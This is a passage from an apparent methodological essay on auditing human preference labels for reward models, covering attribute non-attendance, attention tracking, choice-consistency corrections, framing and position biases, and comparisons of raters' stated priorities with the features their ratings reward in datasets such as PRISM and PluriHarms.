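An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction, such as assuming that the usual estimate is too low. The two-class model would also be a poor choice for this audit. It sets all the weights to zero together, so it can detect raters who click at random but not raters who read carefully for tone and ignore the facts.

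Stated and inferred measures can also give different results for the same people. In the Sarasota data, Hindsley and colleagues found that adjusting for what people said they ignored had no effect on estimated willingness to pay, while using the inferred measure lowered it.

### A small weight can look like zero

The main weakness of the inferred measure is that its zero class can also include people who care a little about the attribute. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) showed this in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, using data from 368 rail and bus commuters in the UK who each made ten choices between trips. The standard model implied that 44% of them ignored the fare, which is hard to believe of people who pay it regularly.

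Hess and colleagues then estimated the second weight on each attribute instead of fixing it at zero. The model fitted much better, and the two weights on the fare were −11.68 and −0.85, so the second was small but clearly not zero. Finally, they kept a zero class but let the weights vary continuously among the people outside it. The share of people ignoring the fare fell from 44% to zero.

In another survey, of 996 rail commuters, the same change reduced the estimated share ignoring the fare from 39% to 16%. The estimated shares ignoring free wifi and flexible tickets fell less, from over 90% to about 80%. High rates are more plausible for these two attributes because many travelers have no use for either. Some non-attendance therefore seems to be real, but many of the high rates in the earlier reviews may be overestimates, since the standard model has often been used to estimate them.

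The same confusion is likely in an audit. A rater with a correctness weight of 0.20 picks the correct response 55% of the time, and after ten or twenty choices is hard to tell from one who ignores correctness. The auditor should fit the model with a zero class, with a freely estimated second weight, and with continuous variation in taste, then report how much the estimated share of raters who ignore correctness changes. If it falls from 40% to 10%, the safest conclusion is that many raters give correctness little or no weight.

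### A shortcut or a preference

An auditor can't tell from the choices alone why someone ignored an attribute, but the reason affects which average to report. *Decision heuristic or preference?* compares two assumptions. If people ignore an attribute only to save effort, they still value it, so the weight among those who consider it applies to everyone. In the invented audit that weight is 1.49, so an error offsets 3.7 doublings of length. If people ignore the attribute because they don't value it, their zero weights belong in the average, which falls to 0.6 × 1.49 = 0.90, and an error offsets 2.2 doublings.

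The study tested which assumption was right for managers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS), who chose between packages of support for dealing with concerns about a clinician's performance. Of those included in the analysis, 330 had contacted the support service before and 113 had not. The researchers reasoned that familiarity makes the choice easier, so if people ignore attributes to save effort, managers who had used the service should do it less. Instead, they did it more. Only 5% of them considered every attribute, compared with 17% of the others, and they were three times as likely to ignore the advice service (37% against 12%).

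Discussion groups held before the survey suggest a reason. Some managers said that the service's advice had not helped, or that they could handle such cases themselves. The study concludes that the differences between the groups reflect preferences. On average, the managers' estimated willingness to pay was 1.18 times as large when the zeros were treated as shortcuts as when they were treated as preferences.

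This evidence is suggestive at best. The study acknowledges that familiar managers may have had routines that let them choose on fewer attributes. Its zero classes may also include people who gave an attribute a small weight. An audit can test the question more directly by marking the error, which removes most of the effort of finding it. Raters who then start choosing the correct response already valued correctness.

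A reward model learns from the choices raters made, whatever the cause, so the pooled weight of 0.80 remains the best predictor of what it will learn about responses that differ only in correctness. The weight of 1.49 is useful for predicting what the developer could gain by helping the other raters notice errors.

### Tracking what raters read

A third approach is to observe people's attention while they choose. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) did this for preference labels in *Tracing How Annotators Think* and released the results as the PreferRead dataset. They recruited 300 raters online to judge 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, with three raters per pair. The text was blurred, and raters revealed it by moving the mouse over it. A word counted as read if the mouse stayed on it for at least 0.16 seconds.

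By that measure, raters read 55% of the words in the responses. This is less careless than it sounds, since readers spend almost no time on words like "the". More worryingly, raters skipped few words at the beginning of a response but more and more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected. De Langis and colleagues plot this as a curve and don't give a single rate for the later parts, but they report that raters skipped an average of 21.7 words in rejected responses and 15.6 in chosen ones. These counts must use a narrower definition of skipping, because 45% of a typical response would be about 60 words.

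Raters therefore often decided before reaching the end. That may be reasonable when one response is obviously worse, but it makes an error in the last paragraph less likely to affect the choice. It could also make correctness seem to matter less in long responses simply because fewer raters reach the error.

Without any tracking, an auditor can check whether raters read full responses by placing the same error near the beginning of some responses and near the end of others. If the weight on correctness falls when the error comes later, some raters probably aren't reading that far. The weight could also differ because an early error makes raters distrust everything after it. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts to encourage raters to finish.

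De Langis and colleagues also examined whether reading habits predict agreement. In 54% of trials, raters returned to a section they had left, most often in the response they eventually chose, and raters who agreed with each other did this more. But raters who agreed had read 58% of the words and raters who disagreed had read 57%, which the researchers take as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality. For an audit of correctness, this is weak reassurance, because two raters who both skip an error can still agree.

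Having to uncover the text with a mouse may itself change how people read. Eye tracking avoids this but usually requires a laboratory, so samples are small. For *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they judged pairs of responses to 360 prompts from an open dataset of conversations. The responses were short, averaging 58 words, and every participant had at least a master's degree. Even so, their eyes never rested on about half of the words, so a low share of words read isn't good evidence that a rater was careless.

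Participants spent slightly longer per word on responses labeled "rejected" in the original dataset than on those labeled "preferred". Because these labels don't record the participants' own choices, the result can't show how their reading led to their decisions.

### What reading data cannot show

Eye and mouse tracking can show where a rater looked, but not which attributes the rater considered. Factual errors, and usually admissions of uncertainty, appear at a specific place in a response, so tracking can show whether a rater reached them. Length and formatting have no specific location, and a rater can see that a response is long and bulleted without reading it. Tone may come from one sentence or from the whole response. Tracking therefore can't establish that a rater ignored length, formatting or tone.

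When the attribute is correctness, eye tracking can identify raters who didn't read the sentence containing the error. Among those who did read it, tracking can't separate raters who missed the error from raters who didn't care. *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making*, a review of eye-tracking research, notes that people can look directly at something and fail to notice it when their attention is elsewhere. A long look is also ambiguous. In one PreferRead example, a rater spent a long time on an odd claim that mayonnaise is used as a weapon, then chose the response that contained it. The rater may have been amused, confused or impressed.

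Eye tracking is more informative when a table gives each attribute its own cell. Grebitus and Roosen (2018), in *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity*, used it in two laboratory experiments with 109 and 117 people. Participants ignored more attributes when they had more options to choose from, so Grebitus and Roosen recommend offering two options instead of four. An earlier study that Hensher describes asked people which attributes they ignored, and found that they considered more attributes as the number of options grew. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which measure is wrong, but their conflicting results are a reason not to rely on either measure alone.

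Hensher also reports that people ignored more attributes when the levels were close together. More raters would probably ignore length in an audit that compares 100 words with 120 than in one that compares 100 with 400. The share of raters who ignore an attribute therefore depends on the levels in the experiment, as the attribute's relative importance does.

### Raters who pay little attention to anything

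Some raters ignore the whole comparison and click at random. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, model this for chatbot users who see two responses and pick one. Users are good judges of answers to their own questions, but nobody pays them to be careful. Cai and Li give each user an attentiveness level η between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that an attentive user prefers response A, the probability that this user picks it is

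P(A wins) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

A user with η = 1 chooses as an attentive person would, and one with η = 0 chooses at random. To estimate η, Cai and Li propose generating the two responses with models of different quality. Attentive users should then pick the stronger model's response more often than inattentive users do.

The choices alone can't separate attentiveness from preference, for much the same reason that pooled choices can't show who ignores correctness. If a user picks the stronger model 60% of the time, p could be 0.6 with full attention or 1.0 with an attentiveness of 0.2. Cai and Li resolve this by assuming that the stronger model's average win rate among attentive users is known and the same for everyone. They suggest estimating that rate from a few dozen comparisons labeled by engineers or language experts.

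The method was tested on 400 simulated users who made 50 choices each, with a reward model standing in for an attentive person. In the main experiments, keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both responses came from the same model, filtering made no difference, because attentive and inattentive users then picked each side equally often.

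These results show that the method can find simulated raters who choose at random, but real raters may read carefully and care about only some attributes. Suppose experts prefer the stronger model's responses 74% of the time because they are more accurate, while the weaker model's responses are warmer. A rater who reads every word and likes warmth might pick the stronger model only 45% of the time. The formula would give that rater an attentiveness of zero, and the filter would discard them despite their consistent preference.

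An audit can measure attention more safely with pairs that don't depend on taste, such as a response that answers the question and one that is plainly off topic. A rater who passes that check but chooses at random between correct and incorrect responses isn't clicking carelessly, so the auditor should keep that rater's choices in the estimate of what the raters reward.

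## Measuring and correcting unreliable and biased choices

Careful raters can be inconsistent too. An auditor can measure how often they contradict themselves by showing them the same pair more than once and, under certain assumptions, can use that rate to correct the estimated effects.

### How often people repeat their choices

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, reran eight published political science studies on subjects such as housing developments and immigrants. Each person made five choices and then saw the first pair again, with left and right swapped. People chose the same option 77% of the time on average, and between 73% and 81% in the individual studies. Choosing at random would give 50%. None of the 9,472 people in their surveys reported noticing the repetition.

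These figures already exclude people who failed an attention check, but such checks don't solve the problem. In another survey by Clayton and colleagues, of 503 people, those who passed the check repeated 81% of their choices, compared with 80% for the whole sample.

Their correction assumes that a person has a definite preference in every pair but reports the opposite with probability τ. Two answers to the same pair agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the repeat rate R is

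R = (1 − τ)² + τ²

which gives

τ = (1 − √(2R − 1)) / 2

If raters repeat 75% of their choices, τ is 0.146, so about 15% of the recorded choices are errors.

Such errors pull every marginal mean toward 50%. If a share m of raters truly prefer a response, the share who choose it is τ + (1 − 2τ)m. Subtracting one marginal mean from another cancels the first τ, so the AMCE is multiplied by 1 − 2τ, which equals √(2R − 1). When the repeat rate R is 75%, this factor is 0.71, and an observed AMCE of 12 points becomes 17 after correction.

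The correction divides every AMCE by the same number, so it doesn't change their ratios. Logit weights don't all change by the same factor, but their ratios change only slightly. With τ at 0.146, the invented correctness weight of 0.80 rises to 1.20 and the length weight of 0.40 rises to 0.57, so an error in a response offsets 2.1 doublings of length instead of 2.0. An auditor who reports only exchange rates can therefore mostly ignore this kind of error in the choices.

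Comparisons between groups of raters are more sensitive to unreliable choices. In one experiment, people aged 55 and over repeated about 87% of their choices, and people aged 18 to 24 repeated about 65%. If both groups had an observed AMCE of 12 points, the corrected values would be 14 for the older group and 22 for the younger. Clayton and colleagues applied the correction to 1,870 differences between groups. It increased 82% of them, reduced 12% and reversed the sign of 5%. They therefore recommend estimating the repeat rate separately for each group.

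The repeat rate is uncertain. If 200 raters each repeat one pair and agree 75% of the time, the 95% confidence interval is 69% to 81%. The corrected AMCE could be from 15 to 19 points, even if the observed 12 were exact. Clayton and colleagues provide formulas that include this uncertainty, and R-universe's *Correct Measurement-Error Bias* documents software that makes the correction.

When a finished experiment contains no repeated pairs, Clayton and colleagues compare each person's choices across different tasks. They plot the rate of agreement against the number of attributes that differ between the tasks, then extend the line to zero differences to estimate the rate for a repeated pair. In all eight studies, the estimate came close to the rate they measured directly.

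### When the correction misleads

The correction treats noise differently from the random utility model. In the invented audit, every rater has a 69% chance of picking the correct response when nothing else differs. If the noise is new each time, a rater gives the same answer twice with probability 0.69² + 0.31², or 57%. From that figure, the correction would give an error rate of 31% and an estimate that 100% of raters truly prefer the correct response.

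Both descriptions fit the same data. Clayton and colleagues advise against the correction if people choose by random utility and make no other errors, though they think this is unlikely in most surveys. An audit should report the uncorrected figures in any case, since a reward model learns from the mistaken choices too. The corrected figures estimate what raters would choose if they made no mistakes.

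Repeated pairs can help an auditor decide between the two descriptions. If τ is constant, raters should be equally consistent on every pair. Under the random utility model, the invented raters would repeat their choice 50% of the time when the responses are evenly matched and 85% of the time in the most lopsided pair. Clayton and colleagues tested 48 combinations of news headlines and sources in two samples and found no clear pattern in which ones people judged consistently. Those combinations were short, though, and written responses may vary more in how hard they are to compare.

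The correction also assumes that raters who prefer the correct response choose against their preference as often as raters who prefer the wrong one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of raters prefer the correct response but choose the wrong one 20% of the time, while the other 20% prefer the wrong response but choose the correct one 5% of the time. The correct response then wins 65% of choices, and raters asked again make the same choice 72.5% of the time. The correction raises the 65% to 72%, still well below the true 80%.

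This method can't detect mistakes that raters repeat. A rater who wants the correct answer but doesn't know where the Stonehenge stones came from may choose the response that says they came from Ireland both times it is shown. The repeat rate would then be perfect even though both choices were mistakes.

### Does a rating always express a preference?

Raters can also be inconsistent because they have no preference to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. These people had no settled opinion but answered anyway, and researchers call their answers non-attitudes. A constructed preference is a judgment that someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

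Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that AI developers should check for unreliable and biased choices before deciding how to combine raters' preferences. They compared each person's ratings of similar prompts, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | How good a response was | How harmful a prompt was |
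| Inconsistent pairs | 136 of 683 (19.9%) | 240 of 673 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The two PRISM rates are far apart, and a robustness check on 43,933 PRISM pairs gives 54.9%. The higher figures are hard to interpret because the method matches prompts, not responses. PRISM collected several models' answers to the same prompt, and raters have good reason to score good and bad answers differently. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs, about half had different responses.

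Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed these down to 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. The ratings differed by 35 points on average. They sorted the cases by judging the content and the pattern of scores:

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
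| Measurement artifact, such as misreading the task | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

These percentages describe only the 44 cases sampled for inconsistency, so they don't estimate how common non-attitudes are among raters. The sample excluded any rater who scored every greeting the same way. The classification also depends on whether the researchers could imagine a stable preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases of generic small talk as non-attitudes. Some raters may also have had a reason to change their scores, because PRISM's opening turns show several responses together and a greeting that looked fine beside one set of responses may have looked poor beside another.

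Ghafouri and colleagues measured how consistently each PluriHarms rater scored the harmfulness of prompts. For each rater, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance in random sets of the same rater's ratings, and treated a high ratio as inconsistency. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

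The 18.6% figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Drawing them from the more consistent half of raters instead of from all raters changed the verdict for 17 prompts, and drawing them from the less consistent half changed it for 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 17 changes would be about 11%, and the 18.6% seems to count both sets of changes.

The ratio is also an imperfect measure of reliability. Prompts about privacy can range from harmless to dangerous, and a rater who distinguishes between them will have a higher variance than one who calls them all harmful. The result shows that the choice of raters affects the verdicts, but not that the stricter verdicts are more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

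### Can a better noise model solve the problem?

One objection is that statisticians already know how to model unreliable raters. A model with reliability factors for raters and effects for individual items could account for the inconsistencies.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models exist and that training on weak preferences can be reasonable. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a random utility model describes that person well. But they argue that each category requires a different action. Developers should drop or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct their preferences, and fix the task where it confuses people. They add that the inconsistency in PluriHarms leans toward permissive judgments, which ordinary noise models don't predict.

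The first reply is more convincing. A model with enough parameters could represent a permissive tendency. But if each rater sees each pair only once, no model can distinguish a rater with no opinion from one whose opinion depends on the wording. That requires extra data, such as repeated pairs and alternative wordings.

Non-attitudes do more harm when they lead to systematic choices than when they lead to random ones. If raters have no opinion about two greetings and choose at random, their labels are wasted, but a reward model reasonably learns that the greetings are about equally good. If the raters instead pick the longer greeting, the reward model learns to prefer length.

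For routine checks, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to find raters who answer almost at random but not to rank the others. With 20 repeats, a rater whose true rate of giving the same answer twice is 75% could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95%. If each rater completes only 20 tasks, auditors can estimate this rate for the group from one repeat per rater, but they shouldn't exclude anyone because of a single repeat.

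### Biases that push choices in one direction

Random errors shrink effects, but other problems can bias choices toward particular responses, however many raters take part. The auditor can detect most of these biases by randomizing the feature suspected of causing them.

| Problem | What reveals it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Position | One side wins more than half the time although the order is random | Randomize the order and include a constant for position |
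| Fatigue | All the weights shrink together in later tasks | Give each rater fewer tasks, with breaks |
| Carryover from earlier tasks | Some weights change in later tasks and others don't | Randomize the order of tasks and compare the results with raters' first tasks |
| Framing | Weights differ between randomly assigned wordings of the instructions | Use the wording from the original labeling job |
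| Format | A rater scores one response higher but chooses the other | Use the format that produced the dataset |
| Social desirability | A sensitive attribute has a different weight when nothing else differs | Vary several attributes at once and don't name them |

**Position.** In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people from seven countries made about 128,000 choices between proposals for regulating AI and picked the first proposal 55.8% of the time. This gives a position constant of 0.23, almost as large as the weight of bullets in the invented audit. It doesn't bias the study's attribute effects because each level appeared equally often in both positions. But if an audit always put the correct response first, a constant of this size would raise its estimated correctness weight from 0.80 to 1.03.

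If the order of responses isn't random, choosing the first more often than the second doesn't prove that position matters. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) found that people preferred the first response in 43% of cases and the second in 37%. But when the same people scored each response separately, they gave top marks to 23% of the first responses and 16% of the second, so they probably preferred the first responses because they were better.

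Tired raters may satisfice, or settle for an easy answer that seems good enough. Wang and colleagues note that earlier conjoint studies found no satisficing with eight choices and six attributes, the numbers they used in their hiring experiment. But those studies used tables, while responses in the invented audit average 233 words. Eight pairs therefore contain about 3,700 words, and 20 pairs contain about 9,300, which take roughly 40 minutes to read. An auditor can't assume that the same number of tasks is safe.

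Earlier tasks can also change what people look for in later ones. The usual AMCE estimate assumes that this doesn't happen, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* explains. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* tested for this by randomizing the order of three topics. The preference for government over company control was 4.0 points stronger in the second topic people saw than in the first, and 2.9 points stronger in the third than in the first. The preference for safety over innovation didn't change significantly. Fatigue would have weakened both preferences, so carryover from earlier topics is the more likely explanation.

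**Framing.** Ghafouri and colleagues compared raters' scores within three pairs of PluriHarms prompts, having judged the two prompts in each pair equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdowns.

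The averages are more informative about bias. For two requests about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters gave the two very different scores, but the averages were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3) because the individual differences mostly canceled out. The two reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, a gap that adding raters wouldn't remove. However, one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may reasonably have thought that ignoring alarms was worse.

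The instructions are the most important thing to test in an audit. Raters may understand "helpful" as informative, supportive or practical. A rater who always takes it to mean supportive will make the same choice nearly every time a pair is repeated, so repeating pairs can't reveal the misunderstanding. The auditor has to ask raters what they thought the word meant.

**Scores and choices.** Dsouza and Kovatchev found that choosing between two responses was about as reliable as scoring each one, after adjusting for chance agreement. Developers often assume that choices give better data. The study used 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. The annotators scored responses from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the same responses or declared no preference. Before the adjustment for chance, two annotators agreed on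 59% of the direct choices and on 54% of the preferences implied by their scores.

The preferences implied by annotators' own scores matched their choices only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one format, and contradictions made up about 12% of cases. Because no annotator repeated the same format, whether scoring or choosing, the study can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency. The two formats also have different weaknesses. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found the same preferences with both, but Chinese respondents gave every proposal higher scores than people elsewhere did. Choices remove such differences in how people use a scale.

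**Social desirability.** Raters may choose the response they think they ought to prefer. They can more easily choose the one they actually prefer when the two responses differ in several ways, because someone who dislikes admissions of uncertainty can claim to have chosen for another reason. *Does Conjoint Analysis Mitigate Social Desirability Bias?* (Horiuchi, Markovich and Yamamoto, 2022) found encouraging evidence that conjoint designs reduce this bias, but the results were exploratory and depended on the statistical model.

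An audit can test whether raters choose differently when their motive is obvious. Suppose the weight on admitting uncertainty is −0.20 when the responses differ in several attributes but +0.10 when they differ only in that one (invented numbers). Extra noise can't explain the change of sign, so raters may be giving the respectable answer when only that attribute differs. An interaction with another attribute could also reverse the sign, so the auditor should check for that.

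### Choosing a response without having to rely on it

Even consistent, sincere survey choices may differ from what people do when something is at stake. This hypothetical bias can go in either direction. Koemle and Yu (2020) report in *Choice experiments in non-market value analysis* that people in transport studies often say they would pay less than they really do. For other private and public goods, stated payments have tended to exceed real ones.

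Incentives explain part of the difference. Someone who would like a new park, and doesn't expect to have to pay for it, can make the park more likely by exaggerating its value. Koemle and Yu describe an experiment by Vossler and colleagues on planting trees along roads and rivers. Willingness to pay was about 30% higher when the survey involved no real payment. Vossler and colleagues concluded that it matters more whether people believe their answers will have consequences than whether the payment is real.

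A 2021 review by Haghani and colleagues also found mixed evidence on the size and direction of the bias in choice experiments. The bias appeared more often in total willingness to pay than in the rates at which people trade one attribute for another. This is mildly reassuring for an audit, which depends mainly on those rates.

A rater's situation is only partly hypothetical, because the response is real. Raters can enjoy its warmth or tire of its length as they read, but they face few of the consequences of an error. A rater who picks the Irish version of the Stonehenge answer, for example, won't repeat the mistake to their children on the trip. Raters' choices may therefore understate how much correctness matters to someone who relies on the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues raise a similar worry about health assistants, which could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment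 instead of what helps them over time.

Whether choosing without consequences counts as a bias depends on what the audit is for. If the aim is to describe what a dataset's raters reward, this is the behavior to measure, and the audit should copy the original pay, instructions and interface. The lack of consequences becomes a problem when the developer treats the weights as a guide to what users need.

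To measure the gap, the auditor can give a random half of the raters a financial stake in their choices. After the last comparison, the computer picks one of the rater's pairs, and the rater answers paid quiz questions using only the response they chose, so a factual error costs them money. Suppose, for illustration, that the correctness weight is 0.80 without the stake and 1.20 with it, while the tone weight is 0.35 in both groups. This would mean that raters care more about errors when they have to rely on the answer. If all the weights were 50% higher with the stake, the raters would probably just be choosing more carefully.

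Paying raters a bonus for agreeing with an expert is a poorer test because it encourages them to predict the expert's choice. It therefore measures their ability to recognize a good answer and hides their own preferences.

A consequence script is cheaper. The auditor truthfully tells raters that developers will use their choices to train a model that other people rely on. The tree-planting experiment suggests that such beliefs can matter, but the script gives raters no personal stake and may encourage them to give the respectable answer. The auditor should assign the script at random and ask raters afterward whether they believed it.

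Some researchers also ask people how certain they are and drop the uncertain choices. In an audit, this could create a new bias. Suppose 69 of 100 raters choose the correct response and 31 choose the wrong one, and 20% of the first group and 50% of the second say they are unsure. Dropping the unsure raters raises the correct response's win rate from 69% to 78%, and its weight from 0.80 to 1.27, although nobody's preference has changed. It is safer to keep every choice and model the uncertain ones as noisier.

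The most direct check is to compare survey choices with real behavior. Some Swiss municipalities used to let citizens vote on immigrants' citizenship applications. In 2015 Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto compared those votes with surveys about hypothetical applicants. The applicants' attributes had similar effects in both, and a conjoint design that showed applicants in pairs matched the votes best.

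This is good evidence that paired choices can predict real decisions. But the Swiss voters were deciding about other people's lives and bore few of the consequences, so they were more like raters than like users who depend on an answer. An AI audit could make a closer comparison by letting people use a response for something they need, then asking them to choose again once they know how it turned out.

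## Comparing what raters say they value with what they reward

An auditor can also ask raters what they value. Their answers, called stated priorities, can help show whether raters meant to reward what they rewarded, which their choices alone don't show. The auditor still needs the choices, because a reward model learns only from them. In the invented audit, raters choose the long, bulleted wrong answer over the short correct one 56% of the time. Raters who say they would never trade accuracy for length probably didn't mean to do so, while raters who say they don't mind small errors may have known what they were choosing.

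### Why priorities and choices can differ

Raters may not know what drives their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have limited access to the causes of their judgments and instead explain those judgments with plausible theories. A rater who assumes that sensible people choose accurate answers will say that accuracy determined their choice, whether or not it did.

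More recent evidence is more favorable to self-reports. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between movies, then report how much weight they had given each of nine attributes. The correlation between a person's reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of movies. About half the people in the home studies used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding such people lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues add that many studies from the 1970s and 1980s wrongly assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes, and so probably misjudged how well people know how they choose.

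Each choice listed the nine attributes for these participants, and the questions afterward named the same nine. Raters lack this advantage because they have to infer accuracy from the text. In the lens model, which the psychologist Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgment in 1955, people use visible cues to judge a quality they can't observe directly. A rater who treats length as a cue to accuracy can truthfully name accuracy as a priority and still reward length.

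A rater's stated priorities and choices may also seem to conflict because the auditor measured the wrong thing. A rater who says they value safety may want responses without dangerous advice, while the auditor measures safety by counting phrases such as "consult a doctor".

Finally, a single stated priority can't represent a preference that changes with the request. In the PRISM data, the weight on length was 1.68 rating points higher in conversations about controversial topics than in unguided ones. Non-attitudes and hypothetical bias can also widen the gap between what raters say they value and what they reward.

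### What PRISM participants said and what they rewarded

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains both what participants said they valued and how they rated models' answers. Before using any model, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important it was that an AI's responses be, for example, "factual and informative". In each conversation, up to four models then answered the participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Afterward, participants rated how well their favorite answer had done on the same attributes and how much each attribute had mattered to their choice.

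Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared what raters say they value with what they reward in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using 1,396 participants and 29,347 rated responses. They measured twelve features of each response's text. Seven stood in for attributes in the survey, which had not asked about the other five. Their regression gives every conversation its own constant, which removes the effect of anything the competing responses share, such as the prompt and how generously the participant rates overall. The table shows the associations for some of the survey's attributes alongside those already given for length, lists and refusals.

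| Text feature | Survey attribute it stands in for | Rating points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | 5.56 |
| Similarity to the prompt | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | None | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Good writing | 1.58 |
| Numbers and capitalized words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Caution phrases | Safety | 0.05 |

The five features the survey left out explained slightly more of the variation in ratings within conversations than the seven stand-ins did. Caution phrases had almost no weight, although participants had given safety an average importance of 80.5. These two findings may be consistent, because responses with more caution phrases didn't seem safer to participants.

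Kirk and colleagues told the models to use at most 50 words, partly to keep length from influencing ratings, and the median response in the analysis had 57. The 5.56-point weight on length therefore describes differences among short answers that models gave in late 2023, and can't show whether people would prefer 400 words to 200.

### Do priorities predict the weights?

The raw slider scores are of little use for identifying trade-offs, since participants gave factuality an average of 88.7 and helpfulness 89.6. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted each participant's average from their scores and divided by their standard deviation. The result, S, shows which attributes a participant rated above the others. S is undefined for the 33 participants who gave all seven attributes the same score.

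They then let the weight on each attribute depend on S:

weight = β + γS

Here β is the weight at S = 0, and γ is the change in weight per unit of S. In the invented audit, β for correctness is 0.80. If γ were 0.20, raters one unit above zero would have a weight of 1.00 and pick the correct response 73% of the time, while raters one unit below would have a weight of 0.60 and pick it 65% of the time. If γ were zero, stated priorities would not predict how strongly a rater rewards correctness.

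Across the seven text measures in PRISM, γ averaged 0.09 rating points (p = 0.30), so the test found no clear link between priorities and weights. The clearest exception was helpfulness (γ = 0.69), but that result was not significant after correction for testing seven attributes.

The result changed when Chen and colleagues measured the attributes in two other ways. The first combined all twelve text features, weighting them by how well they predicted participants' perceptions of an attribute. The second replaced the text features with other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response. To avoid circularity, they built both measures from half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

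| Measure of the attribute | Average γ, tested separately | Average γ, all three together |
|---|---|---|
| One text feature | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Combination of text features | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

People who put factuality above other attributes gave relatively higher ratings to models that others found factual. This link was specific to the attribute. When Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, γ averaged −0.06.

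This is good evidence that stated priorities are informative and that mismatched measures explain part of the apparent gap. It is weaker evidence about how people judge a single response, because the perceptions describe whole models. Averaging over many people also makes these perceptions more reliable than a feature of one text, which could by itself raise γ. Models that did well on one attribute usually did well on the rest (the average correlation was 0.92), so the data contain little separate information about each attribute. After the researchers removed the part common to all seven attributes, γ fell to 0.29 but remained clearly above zero.

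### Why the factuality result says little about truth

For factuality, γ was −0.30 (standard error 0.28) with the text measure. This measure only counts numbers and capitalized words (other than the first word of a sentence) per 100 words. "Most of the smaller stones came from Wales" and "Most of the smaller stones came from Ireland" get the same score because each has one such word in eight, though only the first is true. The estimate therefore doesn't show that people who say they value facts fail to reward them.

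If factuality is measured poorly, even a strong link between what raters say they value and what they reward can look weak. Suppose ratings rise by β + γS points for each standard deviation of true factuality, and the text measure has a correlation of r with true factuality. A regression on the text measure then gives a slope of only about r(β + γS). If r were 0.02, a true γ of 5 points would appear as 0.1. The actual r is unknown because nobody checked the responses for errors, but the measure was almost unrelated even to how factual participants thought a response was (a standardized association of 0.01).

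When factuality was measured by other participants' perceptions, its γ was 0.71, about two standard errors above zero. This doesn't show that people reward truth, because longer responses also seemed more factual to participants, and 61% of the conversations began with a prompt about values or a controversial topic, where there may be no correct answer to reward. PRISM therefore can't be used to measure how much raters value correctness, which would require responses with known errors.

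### Requests and reasons

Participants also wrote open comments on each conversation, and these were more informative about length than the sliders. Chen and colleagues used text rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers. By these rules, 7% of participants asked for shorter answers at least once, and 24% asked for longer ones at least once. For each conversation, Chen and colleagues then calculated the share of the participant's other conversations with a request for shorter answers, minus the share with a request for longer ones.

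Each standard deviation toward brevity on this score lowered the weight on length by 0.78 points. By the same estimate, someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would have a weight about 6.2 points lower, enough to cancel the average preference for length. The link also held when the score used only earlier conversations, so it wasn't just a reaction to the responses participants were rating. Relative priorities on the seven survey attributes added no detectable information about the weight on length (p = 0.17).

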